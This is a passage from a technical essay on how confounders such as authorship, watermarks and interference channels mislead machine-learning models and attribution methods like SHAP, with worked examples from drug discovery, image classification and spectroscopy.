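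Blevins and Quigley call this signal "chemist style", but much of it may be structural similarity between molecules from the same project. Replacing a benzene ring with a pyridine ring creates a new scaffold, so a scaffold split can still put close relatives in both the training and test sets. Blevins and Quigley show that two molecules by the same author are, on average, barely more similar than two by different authors. Owl Posting's *The ML drug discovery startup trying really, really hard to not cheat* takes this as a sign that the usual similarity filters cannot remove the problem. But average similarity can be low even when each molecule has close relatives. If a chemist has worked on ten series of equal size, nine out of ten pairs of that chemist's molecules come from different series, and a classifier needs only a few close relatives to recognise a molecule.

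### From the author to the activity

For the second stage, Blevins and Quigley used activity measurements for the same authors' compounds. They called a compound active against a protein if one micromolar or less produced the measured effect, which was true of about a quarter of the compound-protein pairs. A typical split had around 300,000 pairs for training and 80,000 for validation.

The author-only model received the 1,815 author probabilities and a code for the protein, but not the fingerprint. The table gives results for this model and the others as means and standard deviations over five random splits by scaffold. Average precision measures how well a model ranks active compounds near the top, and for a random ranking it equals the share of compounds that are active.

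| Input to the model | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 0.500 ± 0.000 | 0.249 ± 0.036 |
| Molecular weight and protein | 0.517 ± 0.043 | 0.288 ± 0.079 |
| Author probabilities and protein | 0.652 ± 0.064 | 0.399 ± 0.107 |
| Fingerprint and protein | 0.656 ± 0.067 | 0.430 ± 0.107 |
| Author probabilities, fingerprint and protein | 0.658 ± 0.065 | 0.415 ± 0.111 |

Authorship can predict activity because laboratories return to the same scaffolds and proteins, and because they differ in how many of their published compounds are active. Suppose two laboratories each publish 100 compounds tested on one protein. The first has spent years developing drugs against that protein and reports 70 actives. The second works on a different protein, tests this one only to rule out side effects, and reports 10. A model that predicts from the laboratory alone would give every compound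 from the first a probability of 0.7 and every compound from the second 0.1. Its AUROC over all 200 compounds would be 0.81. Within either laboratory it would be 0.5, because all the compounds would have the same predicted probability.

This makes the laboratory a confounder, but one that is hard to separate from chemical signal, since the first laboratory may keep using its scaffold because earlier tests showed that it binds.

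### How much the near-tie proves

The author-only model receives structural information indirectly, because the author probabilities it takes as input are calculated from the fingerprint. Blevins and Quigley therefore go too far when they write that it "never sees molecular structure at all". The probabilities describe a molecule in fair detail by its resemblance to 1,815 bodies of work. Blevins and Quigley confirmed this by training simple linear models to recover individual fingerprint bits from the author probabilities, with a median AUROC of about 0.9. They read the result as evidence that chemistry and authorship are tightly entangled in public data. It also means that the author-only model could be using chemistry.

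A cleaner test would give the model each paper's recorded authors instead of predicted ones, so that its inputs aren't computed from the molecule's structure. Blevins and Quigley don't report such a test. They also describe a single author classifier but five later splits, so the classifier had probably been trained on many of the validation molecules, labeled with their authors. Its predictions for those molecules partly reflect memorized labels, and the author-only model might do worse on compounds that neither model was trained on.

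The protein's identity alone is also a useful predictor if, for example, 60% of the compounds tested on one protein are active and only 5% of those tested on another are. The molecular-weight baseline's AUROC of 0.517 seems to rule this out only if the baseline also received the protein as an input. The results table lists its inputs as molecular weight and protein, but the appendix describes a model that uses molecular weight only. If the appendix is right, we don't know how much of the 0.652 and the 0.656 comes from the protein code that both models received. Blevins and Quigley say they also shuffled the proteins as a check, but they give no figures, and a model that relied only on each protein's share of actives would fail that check too.

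The two scores are also close partly because both are low. With an AUROC of 0.656, the structure model has learned little about which compounds bind, so it is not hard to match. To use a fragment for one protein only, a tree has to branch on that protein's code and then on the fragment, and this model had at most 800 small trees to cover all the proteins. A stronger structure model might score well above the author-only model. The gap is already wider in average precision, but at 0.03 it is small compared with the spread between splits.

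Two models with equal scores may still use different information, since they could be right about different compounds. Adding the author probabilities to the fingerprint raised the AUROC by only 0.002, but a small gain is expected because those probabilities were themselves calculated from a fingerprint. Adding the fingerprint to the author probabilities is a more informative test. It raised the AUROC by only 0.006, so this type of model gained little from the structure beyond what the author probabilities already provided.

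### What SHAP would show

Blevins and Quigley did not compute SHAP values, but we can reason about what SHAP would show for the fingerprint model. Suppose many of the active compounds from the first laboratory carry a morpholine ring, and the model raises its prediction when the ring is present. The ring may be there because it binds the protein, or because the laboratory habitually attaches it to make compounds dissolve better. As with gas and drift, the same data would give the ring the same attribution either way. A chemist could easily find a reason why morpholine should bind, and it would sound equally plausible in both cases. A fingerprint also has no empty region, like the one in the olive oil spectra, where a high attribution would be suspicious.

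Ranking fragments by attribution can make a model that relies on which laboratory made a compound look chemically sensible. Suppose the average prediction is 0.25 and the model gives one compound 0.75. A fragment that binds the protein contributes 0.10, and twenty fragments typical of the laboratory contribute 0.02 each. The binding fragment ranks first, but the laboratory's fragments together account for 0.40 of the 0.50 difference from the average. Adding up their attributions would reveal this, but requires knowing which fragments to add, and the author classifier could identify them. The total would still be ambiguous, since the laboratory may use those fragments often because they make compounds active.

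*Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* shows how real fragments can be wrongly credited even when no laboratory is involved. In one of its artificial data sets, a molecule "binds" if it contains a benzene ring, an alkyne and a hydroxyl group. The attributions also marked ethers, which the rule doesn't include, because ethers often connect these groups in the database that supplied the molecules. Adding inactive molecules with some but not all of the required groups improved the attributions, though they still marked irrelevant atoms.

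### An earlier case: the DUD-E benchmark

Chemists had already encountered a similar problem in DUD-E, a benchmark for programs that search for molecules likely to bind a given protein. It covers 102 proteins, with 22,886 active compounds and over a million "decoys" presumed inactive. Its designers matched the decoys to the actives in properties such as weight and charge. They also discarded the candidate decoys most similar in structure to the actives, because these might bind too.

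Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, trained neural networks on three-dimensional models of each compound docked in its protein. The average AUROC was 0.98. They then replaced the protein with a single dummy atom and trained new networks, which also averaged 0.98. As with the two models of Blevins and Quigley, this comparison shows only that the protein was unnecessary. But Chen and colleagues also tested the original networks with the protein removed. The AUROC changed by 0.0006 on average, so those networks were hardly using the protein.

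Attributions would probably have worked here too, because the protein and the compound had separate inputs, and the protein's would have received very little. They would have been less helpful in explaining how the networks recognised actives from the compound alone. To find that out, Chen and colleagues tested compound-only networks across proteins, first with the original decoys and then with compounds known to be active on other proteins in their place:

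| Protein used for testing | AUROC with the original decoys | AUROC with other proteins' actives as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| Similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| Different function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

A network trained on one protein should not be able to pick out compounds that bind an unrelated one. The 0.618 therefore suggests that the networks had learned what decoys look like, and replacing the decoys removed that advantage. The 0.927 is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the resemblance among compounds that bind the same protein and count this as a bias, but those compounds may also share the groups that bind.

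Seven years later, Walters complained in *Please Stop Fishing in the Bathtub!* that researchers still use DUD-E to validate machine-learning models. Walters trained simple fingerprint models on one kinase (a type of enzyme) at a time, and most of them easily separated actives from decoys for the other kinases. The benchmark's designers had warned against using it for methods that compare two-dimensional structures. Models trained on ChEMBL could also score well simply by recognising compounds from their training data. *When Does Context Help?* (2026) checked ten of the proteins and found that an average of 50% of the DUD-E actives were also in its ChEMBL training data, compared with 0.08% of the decoys.

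### Baselines that know only the source

Blevins and Quigley recommend that every benchmark include a source-only baseline, a model given only information about where the data came from, or that information plus the protein. *AI for Drug Discovery Models Often Do Not Learn as Expected*, a position paper, generalises the idea to "misaligned baselines", which use signals chosen to have little to do with what the main model should learn. *Assay-Based Machine Learning* (2025) provides a simple example. It found that the average activity of an assay's training compounds predicts the activity of test compounds from the same assay surprisingly well.

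*Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the author study and repeats its two stages on five materials data sets. One model predicted the authors, journal and year of publication from a material's composition or structure, and another predicted the material's properties from those predictions. Jablonka trained both models on the same training data in each round, which avoids the overlap described above.

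In the most striking result, a model that used only predicted bibliographic data predicted whether a perovskite solar cell was among the 10% most efficient with an accuracy of 0.900, against 0.899 for the direct model. But a model that always predicted "no" would also score about 0.90, so the agreement may mean that neither model learned much. The same baseline applies to heat-resistant porous crystals, where the bibliographic model scored 0.901 and the direct model 0.923. Jablonka warns that the size of the effect depends on the measure, and that for the porous crystals it shrinks or vanishes under other measures.

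The results for light-emitting molecules are more convincing. The bibliographic model predicted their emission wavelength better than a simple average did, though worse than the direct model, and it worked about as well with recorded bibliographic data as with predicted data. For battery capacity, it did no better than the average. So the shortcut exists in some data sets and not in others, and a researcher has to check each one.

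A strong source-only baseline, like the gas-sensor readings from before the gas arrives, shows that a shortcut is available but not that a given structure model uses it. One easy check on a model is to calculate its AUROC for each protein within each laboratory's compounds, where the laboratory's identity can't help. Even this doesn't remove every confounder. Owl Posting reports a suggestion from Blevins and Quigley's company that chemists add more elaborate groups as they gain confidence in a series, so elaborate structures could predict activity within a single laboratory.

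### Keeping authors apart

An author-disjoint split puts all of a laboratory's compounds in either the training data or the test data. Blevins and Quigley propose such splits but report no results with them, although this is the most obvious next experiment on their own data.

Keeping each author's papers entirely in either the training set or the test set is difficult. If one author has published with a second, and the second with a third, all their papers must go in the same set. In a field where people collaborate and change jobs, such chains could join most of the literature into one block. A workable compromise is to hold out one laboratory at a time and drop every training paper that shares an author with it. Many compounds also appear in several papers. For this reason, *A curated multi-endpoint drug-protein bioactivity dataset with construct-aware protein targets* (2026) keeps the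 source of each measurement and recommends assigning measurements to the training or test set before averaging them.

The author-only model would also be worth running on such a split. None of the authors in its training data would have made the test compounds, so any success beyond what the protein code provides would have to come from the compounds' resemblance to those authors' work. This extra success would roughly indicate how much transferable chemistry the author probabilities contain. If the structure model kept its score while the author-only model's score dropped, that would be good evidence that the structure model had learned something that holds in other laboratories.

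If both fell, the cause would be unclear, as it was for the bacterial model on other instruments. *Can phenotypic activity be predicted without experimental readouts?* (2026) splits a collection of cell images by the laboratory that produced them, and notes that the laboratories also differed in their compounds, experimental conditions and share of actives.

### New measurements

Blevins and Quigley founded Leash Bio, a company that measures its own binding data and trains models on them, so they have a commercial interest in the weaknesses of public data. Its compounds come from libraries that combine building blocks by the million, which largely removes the individual chemist's habits. According to Owl Posting, whose essay the founders checked before publication, the company compared its model, Hermes, with Boltz-2, a well-known model trained on public data:

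| Test data | Boltz-2 | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Leash's own measurements, with compounds unlike those in Boltz-2's training data | 0.577 | 0.761 |
| Published measurements derived from ChEMBL | 0.755 | 0.703 |

Each model did better than the other on the kind of data it was trained on. Boltz-2's low score on the new compounds could mean that it had relied on the habits of published chemists, or that the compounds were too unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity alone can cause a low score. In Leash's 2024 public competition, entrants trained models on 133 million such compounds, and the winning entry performed close to chance on a library built from entirely different parts.

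Hermes learned binding only from Leash's measurements, so it could not have learned which authors publish active compounds. Its score of 0.703 on published data suggests that those data contain binding chemistry that a model can detect without information about authorship.

A second laboratory could test which explanation holds for a particular model by making new compounds. In the morpholine example, it would add the ring to molecules the first laboratory would never have made, remove it from some of the first laboratory's actives, and measure all the resulting compounds on the same protein. If the model's predictions change with the ring but the measured activities don't, the high attribution correctly shows that the model relies on the ring, even though the ring doesn't explain the compounds' activity.

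## Watermarked images: attributions when the confounder is planted

Nobody knows for certain which fragments in ChEMBL reflect a laboratory's habits, so we can't check whether a SHAP map of those fragments is right. Most real chemical data have this problem. But an experimenter who plants a confounder knows where it is and how closely it tracks the labels. Photographs are convenient for this because it is easy to add a watermark to more pictures of one class than of another.

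### The tag on the horse photographs

A real photographer's mark made such checks popular. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well. The paper explained their predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction backwards through a model and divides it among the inputs step by step.

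For some horse pictures, the network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's map highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. Cutting it out clearly weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" prediction but barely changed the network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

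The heat map suggested that the Fisher-vector classifier relied on the tag, and cutting and pasting the tag confirmed it. With only that map, a reader couldn't have told whether the tag stood out because the classifier relied on it or because bright lettering stands out anyway. The network's map helps by showing that a tag doesn't dominate every heat map of these pictures, though the comparison isn't clean, since LRP needs different rules for the two types of model.

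### False alarms in medical images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds, with a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background) added to one class. They then added the signal to images that a network had put in other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the linked class. They classified a network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal.

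They then gave tagged images to both kinds of network and compared the attribution maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Their similarity score is 1 for identical images. These are the results for Integrated Gradients, the closest of their four attribution methods to GradientSHAP:

| Task | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
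| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On the dog breeds, the maps resembled the ideal almost equally whether or not the network relied on the tag. Someone who saw only the normal network's map could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the network relied on the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with heat maps. Warning people about such signals didn't lower the heat-map rating. The median fell to 2 only for people who had received the warning and used a method that scores concepts named in advance.

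The similarity scores are hard to interpret by themselves. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found that random heat maps of simple shapes could score 0.965 on the same measure. As an alternative test, they trained 100 networks that relied on a planted signal and 100 that did not, for each of three signals. They then trained another classifier to tell from an Integrated Gradients map which kind of network the map came from. On maps from new networks, this classifier was right 72 to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

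The maps therefore contain information about reliance, but often not in a form people can see. Extracting it took 140 training networks per signal and knowledge of the signal, which a chemist looking for an unknown confounder doesn't have.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, included GradientSHAP in a larger experiment. They made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the linked version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures were partly covered by a pale, translucent watermark. In the balanced version, the watermark appeared on half of each. The third version had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits and five sets of starting weights, and tested every network on all three versions.

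| Training data | AUROC, linked test data | AUROC, balanced test data | AUROC, no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

In the linked data, the watermark alone would give an AUROC of 0.80. The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 when the link disappears shows that the networks in the first row relied on the watermark. The networks trained on balanced data did about equally well on all three test sets.

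The team then explained each test picture twice, once with the watermark and once without. They took the absolute value of every attribution, averaged these values over the watermark's pixels, and divided by their average over the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means the watermarked area received the same attribution per pixel as the rest of the picture. The table gives this ratio for GradientSHAP, averaged over cats and dogs. The last two rows apply the same calculation to the picture's brightness values and to the output of a simple edge-detection filter, neither of which involves a trained model.

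| Source of the map | With watermark | Without watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on linked data | 1.83 | 1.11 |
| Network trained on balanced data | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| Network trained without watermarks | 2.32 | 1.18 |
| Brightness values | 1.40 | 0.98 |
| Edge filter | 1.69 | 1.06 |

Across all three kinds of network, whether the test picture had the watermark explained 63% of the variation in this ratio, and the training data explained 10%. In the comparison that matters most for finding a confounder, linked against balanced training, the figures were 68% and 2%. The training data explained 2 or 3% in that comparison for the other four methods (Integrated Gradients, Deconvolution and two versions of LRP). Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly reflect salience (how much a feature stands out in the picture), largely independently of the model.

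The 2% understates the difference because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the contrast between those two groups produces most of the variation. Among watermarked pictures alone, the published means and standard errors imply that linked or balanced training explains roughly 10% of the variation. A randomly chosen watermarked picture explained for a linked network would have a higher ratio than one explained for a balanced network about two times in three, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to judge a single map.

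"Largely independent of the model" is also too strong. The networks trained without watermarks gave a ratio of 2.32 on the same test pictures, and only the networks differed. Their high ratio may even be correct, because they had no chance to learn to ignore the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the linked test data, so the watermark did disturb their predictions. The balanced networks may also have used the watermark's pixels, to subtract it from the picture underneath. In both cases, a high attribution would correctly indicate that the pixels affect the output, but not that the network treats the watermark as a sign of a dog.

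Taking absolute values removes that last distinction. Suppose the watermark has four pixels. Their attributions towards "dog" might be +1, +1, +1 and +1 in a network that uses the watermark as evidence for a dog, and +1, −1, +1 and −1 in one that only corrects for it. The average absolute value is 1 in both networks, but the sums are 4 and 0. Summing the signed attributions within the watermark might therefore have separated the linked networks from the balanced ones more clearly. Still, heat maps often show absolute values, so the experiment is a fair test of what many people look at.

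### Why bright pixels get more attribution

Part of the explanation is in the formula for GradientSHAP. According to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of the software that Clark and colleagues used, the attribution of one pixel is roughly

$$\phi_i\approx(x_i-x'_i)\times g_i$$

where *x* is the pixel's value, *x′* is its value in the reference and *g* is the average gradient between the two. The reference in this experiment was all zeros, a black picture. For the same gradient, a bright pixel then gets more attribution than a dark one, and a black pixel gets none. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this with a killer whale that a network identified correctly. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients cannot mark the black parts of the whale, whatever the network used.

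Clark and colleagues tested the effect of brightness by reversing the colour scale, so that 0 meant the brightest value and 1 the darkest. They retrained the networks, and the AUROCs hardly changed. But for all three kinds of network, GradientSHAP now gave the watermarked area less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent.

A model with one pixel shows how this can happen. Its output is half the pixel's brightness, which is 0.3 without the watermark and 0.9 with it. The outputs are therefore 0.15 and 0.45 on either scale, but the attributions depend on the reference:

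| Colour scale | Reference | Attribution without watermark | Attribution with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 is brightest | 0 (black) | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0 is brightest | 0 (white) | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| Either | Pictures with and without the watermark, half each | −0.15 | 0.15 |

Reversing the scale changes the all-zero reference from black to white, so the attributions in the first two rows explain the same output relative to different references. With real pictures as background data, the scale no longer matters, and the watermark's absence counts as much as its presence, as it should in the linked data, where a missing watermark is evidence for a cat.

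Some of the team's result therefore comes from the reference and may not apply to every SHAP analysis. Captum recommends using more than one reference, but using real images as references does not fully solve the problem. According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, a zero reference makes Integrated Gradients underrate dark pixels, while a related method that averages over many references overrates the background. *BEE Metric-Adapted Explanations via Baseline Exploration-Exploitation* notes that there is no consensus on which reference to use.

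The reference, too, is only part of the explanation. Deconvolution, which passes modified gradients back to the pixels without multiplying by a difference from the reference, gave the watermark extra attribution on both colour scales, as did one version of LRP. Clark and colleagues suspect that these two methods respond to sharp edges.

Their second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures. It used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with lightness as one of three input channels. To link lightness to class, they darkened half the animal pictures and lightened half the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these data had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when darkening and lightening were equally common in both classes.

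For a network trained on data that link lightness to class, darkness is as good a sign of an animal as brightness is of a vehicle, so a measure of reliance should give lightness more attribution in both darkened and lightened pictures. GradientSHAP gave it more in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of the training data. Deconvolution came closer to the expected result, giving lightness slightly more attribution in both kinds of picture for networks trained on the linked data and showing no noticeable difference for the others.

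### Tall peaks in a spectrum

If the formula favours bright pixels, it should also favour tall peaks. This is an inference, because Clark and colleagues tested no spectra. Suppose a linear model uses two bands. A protein band has a height of 1.0 in every sample, and the model gives it a weight of 0.1. A trace band has a height of 0.05 in contaminated samples and 0 in clean ones, with a weight of 1. These are the attributions for a contaminated sample:

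| Reference | Protein band | Trace band |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Half contaminated, half clean samples | 0 | 0.025 |

The protein band's height never changes, so it cannot help separate the classes, yet it ranks first with the zero reference. Tall peaks usually have a chemical assignment, so a method that ranks them highly tends to produce maps that look chemically sensible.

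Preprocessing can change this. If a researcher standardises each wavelength across the samples, zero becomes the average spectrum and the constant band gets zero attribution. Standardising each spectrum as a whole doesn't do this, because a tall peak stays far from zero. A quick check, modelled on Clark's brightness values and edge filter, is to rank the wavelengths by their average height and compare this ranking with the one from SHAP. If the two are nearly the same, the match with known bands may be weak evidence about the model.

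The image results may not carry over in full, because Clark and colleagues tested only small convolutional networks of one general design, with default settings for the attribution methods. By default, GradientSHAP in Captum draws only five random points per picture, which makes single maps noisy. Noise can't explain the overall pattern, though, because Integrated Gradients uses no random sampling and gave nearly the same figures. Clark and colleagues also did not compute exact Shapley values or test tree models.

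Trees should be less vulnerable. Stretching or reversing a feature's scale doesn't change how a tree can split the data on that feature, and TreeSHAP doesn't multiply by the feature's height. The SHAP ranking of Li's LightGBM model for resistant bacteria should therefore not place a mass peak higher just because it is tall. Exact computation alone wouldn't solve the problem for the two bands above, because with an all-zero reference the exact Shapley values of that linear model are also 0.10 and 0.05.

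### Comparing with a model trained without the link

Clark's experiment suggests a control for neural networks, which is to train a second model on data in which the suspected link is broken and compare the two models' attributions on the same samples. The balanced network's ratio was 1.67, so most of the excess in the linked network's ratio of 1.83 would have been there without the link. Without this comparison, the 1.83 would have looked like clear evidence of reliance on the watermark.

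The comparison data must contain the suspected feature, but without its link to the label. If Clark and colleagues had compared the linked networks only with those trained without watermarks, which had a ratio of 2.32, the linked networks would have seemed to rely less on the watermark. Networks with random weights can't replace the comparison model either, because they have learned neither to use the feature nor to ignore it.

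Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this control for medical images in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They compare the network under test with two others, one trained for the same task on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected confounder. They rank the regions of the image by attribution for each network, then calculate how closely the tested network's ranking follows the confounder network's after adjusting for the balanced network's ranking.

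In one test, the networks classified chest X-rays by whether there was fluid around the lungs, and the confounder was the patient's sex. Sex predicted the diagnosis in all but 50 of the 10,000 training images, and the correlation between the adjusted rankings was 0.76 to 0.92. The correlation fell towards zero as Achara and colleagues raised the share of exceptions to 40%. They used Grad-CAM and LRP, so the control still needs testing with SHAP. They also warn that a balanced network may still use the shortcut to some extent.

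*Hide and Seek* (2026) varied the share of images containing a planted shortcut in 11 steps, from none to all. It measured each network's reliance on the shortcut by the accuracy lost on clean images. The attributions that its own method gave to whole concepts correlated with this loss on two data sets (0.85 and 0.82). None of the three variants of a rival method tracked the loss on both. Attributions can therefore track reliance across a series of networks, even if a single map is hard to read.

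Suppose 80 of the technician's 100 contaminated powder samples and 20 of the 100 clean ones came from damp July, and the rest from January. Keeping 20 samples of each combination of month and contamination status breaks the link between the two, but leaves only 80 of the 200 samples. The technician should therefore also train the linked model on 80 samples, chosen to keep the original proportions, so that both models have the same amount of training data. The technician should train each model from several sets of starting weights and compute all the attributions with the same test samples and background data. If humidity's attribution is higher in the linked models by clearly more than it varies between retrainings, the link has probably changed how the model uses humidity.

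This requires some samples of every combination. If all the contaminated powders had arrived in July, the technician would have to measure new ones. The wind-tunnel data has a similar gap, since some gases were recorded only in their own weeks. Once balanced samples exist, the technician can also run a simpler test by holding some of them out of training and running the original classifier on them. A drop like the one from 0.92 to 0.79 shows, without any attributions, that the classifier relies on something linked to the season. Comparing attributions can then help to find the feature responsible.

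## Features that cancel interference: why an attribution is not evidence of a cause

Clark and colleagues' balanced networks may have used the watermark's pixels only to subtract the watermark from the picture underneath. Many instruments have a channel that measures interference so that it can be subtracted, such as a humidity sensor beside an array of gas sensors. Such a suppressor doesn't predict the label by itself, but it can still rank near the top of a SHAP plot, even though it is neither a chemical signal nor a confounder.

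### Two channels and one background

Suppose channel 1 of an instrument records an analyte (the substance of interest) plus a background, and channel 2 records only the background:

$$x_1=s+b,\qquad x_2=b$$

The analyte *s* and the background *b* are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best model for the analyte is *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which recovers *s* exactly. Without channel 2, the best estimate is *x*₁/2, which explains only half the variance in *s*. A classifier that labels samples as above or below average in the analyte is right 75% of the time using channel 1 alone, 50% using channel 2 alone, and 100% using both.

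For a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its weight times its deviation from its average, so channel 1 gets *x*₁ and channel 2 gets −*x*₂. Channel 1 varies √2 times as much as channel 2, so channel 2's share of the total mean absolute attribution is 1/(1 + √2), or 41%. In a sample with *s* = 0 and *b* = 2, the attributions are +2 and −2, although the sample has an average amount of analyte and the output is 0.

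Conditional SHAP needs the expected output for each set of known channels:

| Known channels | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Channel 1 | (*s* + *b*)/2 |
| Channel 2 | 0 |
| Both | *s* |

Channel 2 adds nothing when it comes first and *s* − (*s* + *b*)/2 when it comes second. Its attribution is the average of the two, (*s* − *b*)/4, and channel 1 gets (3*s* + *b*)/4. Channel 2's share of the mean absolute attribution is now 31%, lower than before but still far from zero.

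The model's use of channel 2 is justified, but a model that relies on a confounder could produce the same plot. Suppose channel 1 has no background to remove, channel 2 is a humidity reading, and the contaminated batches happened to arrive in dry weather. If training gives humidity a weight of −1, its marginal SHAP value is again −*x*₂, because the attribution reflects the weight, whatever the reason for it.

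The correlation between channel 2 and the labels helps to distinguish the two cases, because it is zero for the background channel and clearly negative for humidity. But a feature that correlates with the label can also cancel interference. In the gas-sensor example, the baseline differed between the two gases, yet the model 3(*x* − *b*) used it only to subtract the drift.

### Should a suppressor get any attribution?

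Some researchers regard a high attribution to a suppressor as a fault in the method. Martin and Haufe trace the argument to a 2014 paper on brain imaging, in which Haufe and colleagues observed that even the weights of a linear model mark suppressors as relevant. Wilming and colleagues showed in 2023 that many popular explanation methods are susceptible too. (In their own example the Shapley value of the suppressor was zero, but Martin and Haufe point out that this holds only for that example and one particular approximation.)

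This work led to a criterion called the statistical association property. A method satisfies it if it gives importance only to features statistically associated with the label. Neither marginal nor conditional SHAP satisfies it in the two-channel example.

Examining one feature at a time easily satisfies the criterion. Regressing each channel on the analyte gives a slope of 1 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2. The remedy that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 amounts to these separate regressions when the data are normally distributed.

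But some features matter only in combination. Suppose two features are each −1 or +1 at random, and the label is their product. Neither feature is associated with the label, so the criterion requires zero for both, yet together they determine the label completely. (Martin and Haufe make this point with features that are 0 or 1, for which it fails. The product is then 1 half the time when the first feature is 1, and never when it is 0, so each feature is informative by itself.)

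The usual reply is that an attribution is meant to describe the model, not the world. The model *x*₁ − *x*₂ depends on channel 2, and an attribution of zero would hide that dependence. If that channel's detector fails and always reports the average, the estimate again contains the whole background, and the error becomes as large as the signal.

This reply seems right for someone who wants to know what a classifier relies on, but it also limits what a high attribution can show. Lamens and Bajorath distinguish an explanation, which a computer extracts from a model, from a causal relationship, in which the features behind the prediction directly cause the event. They write that establishing a causal relationship typically takes experiments. Sarpong and Commey similarly warn that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely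 state.

### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe show how a suppressor can mislead a reader with a medical example. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The measured glucose is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where *C* is the carbohydrate in the breakfast (60 g on average), *Y* is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and *U* is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, and breakfast has nothing to do with who has it.

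The best model still uses *C*, to correct the glucose reading. For a reading of 135, it gives a 91% probability of diabetes after a breakfast with 50 g of carbohydrate and 28% after one with 70 g, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the glucose. High values of *C* therefore get negative Shapley values, which a reader could mistake for evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

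Glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes. The causes are independent in the population but linked among patients with the same glucose reading, because a patient who lacks one cause is more likely to have the other. Martin and Haufe compute their Shapley values from the data rather than from a trained model, but marginal SHAP on the best model would also be negative for a large breakfast, because the model lowers its estimate when breakfast was large.

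Their remedy, cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley), changes how the other features enter the calculation. The contribution of feature *Xⱼ* in the context of a set *S* becomes

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,do(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)]$$

The notation *do(S)* means setting the features in *S* to given values, which disconnects them from their usual causes. The feature under study is only observed. Once glucose is set by hand, its value gives no information about breakfast or diabetes, so *C* gets an attribution of zero. Knowing about the breakfast still helps to interpret the glucose value, but that benefit is now included in glucose's attribution.

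Martin and Haufe tested the idea in three further settings:

- They generated 3,000 random linear systems and measured how including a second feature changed the importance of a first. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it changed the importance a great deal, and setting it by intervention hardly changed it.
- In a simulated diabetes task with glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index, ordinary Shapley values made a high index look protective. With cc-Shapley it raised the risk, as doctors would expect.
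- In real measurements of proteins in cells, the task was to predict the amount of one protein, PKA. Many high values of a second protein, P38, got negative Shapley values. The cc-Shapley values stayed closer to the relationship of each protein alone with PKA.

The protein result is the weakest of the three because closeness to the one-at-a-time relationship is a doubtful measure of success. Martin and Haufe themselves argue that one-at-a-time importance is not enough.

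The method also has limitations. The cc-Shapley values need not add up to the prediction minus the average. Eight features give 1,024 combinations of feature and context, each of which needs up to two fitted models, so applying the method to a spectrum would require approximations. The researcher must also know the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

Even with two channels, the attributions depend on the causal graph. If channel 2 is the background itself and causes part of channel 1, as breakfast causes part of the glucose, cc-Shapley gives channel 1 (3*s* + *b*)/4 and channel 2 zero. In most instruments, though, an unmeasured background affects both channels, and channel 2 does not cause channel 1. Setting channel 2 by hand then leaves the background in channel 1 unchanged and unknown, so channel 1 gets only (*s* + *b*)/2, and the explanation no longer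 shows that channel 2 helps. Martin and Haufe exclude this case by assuming that there are no hidden common causes.

### Changing the input and changing the substance

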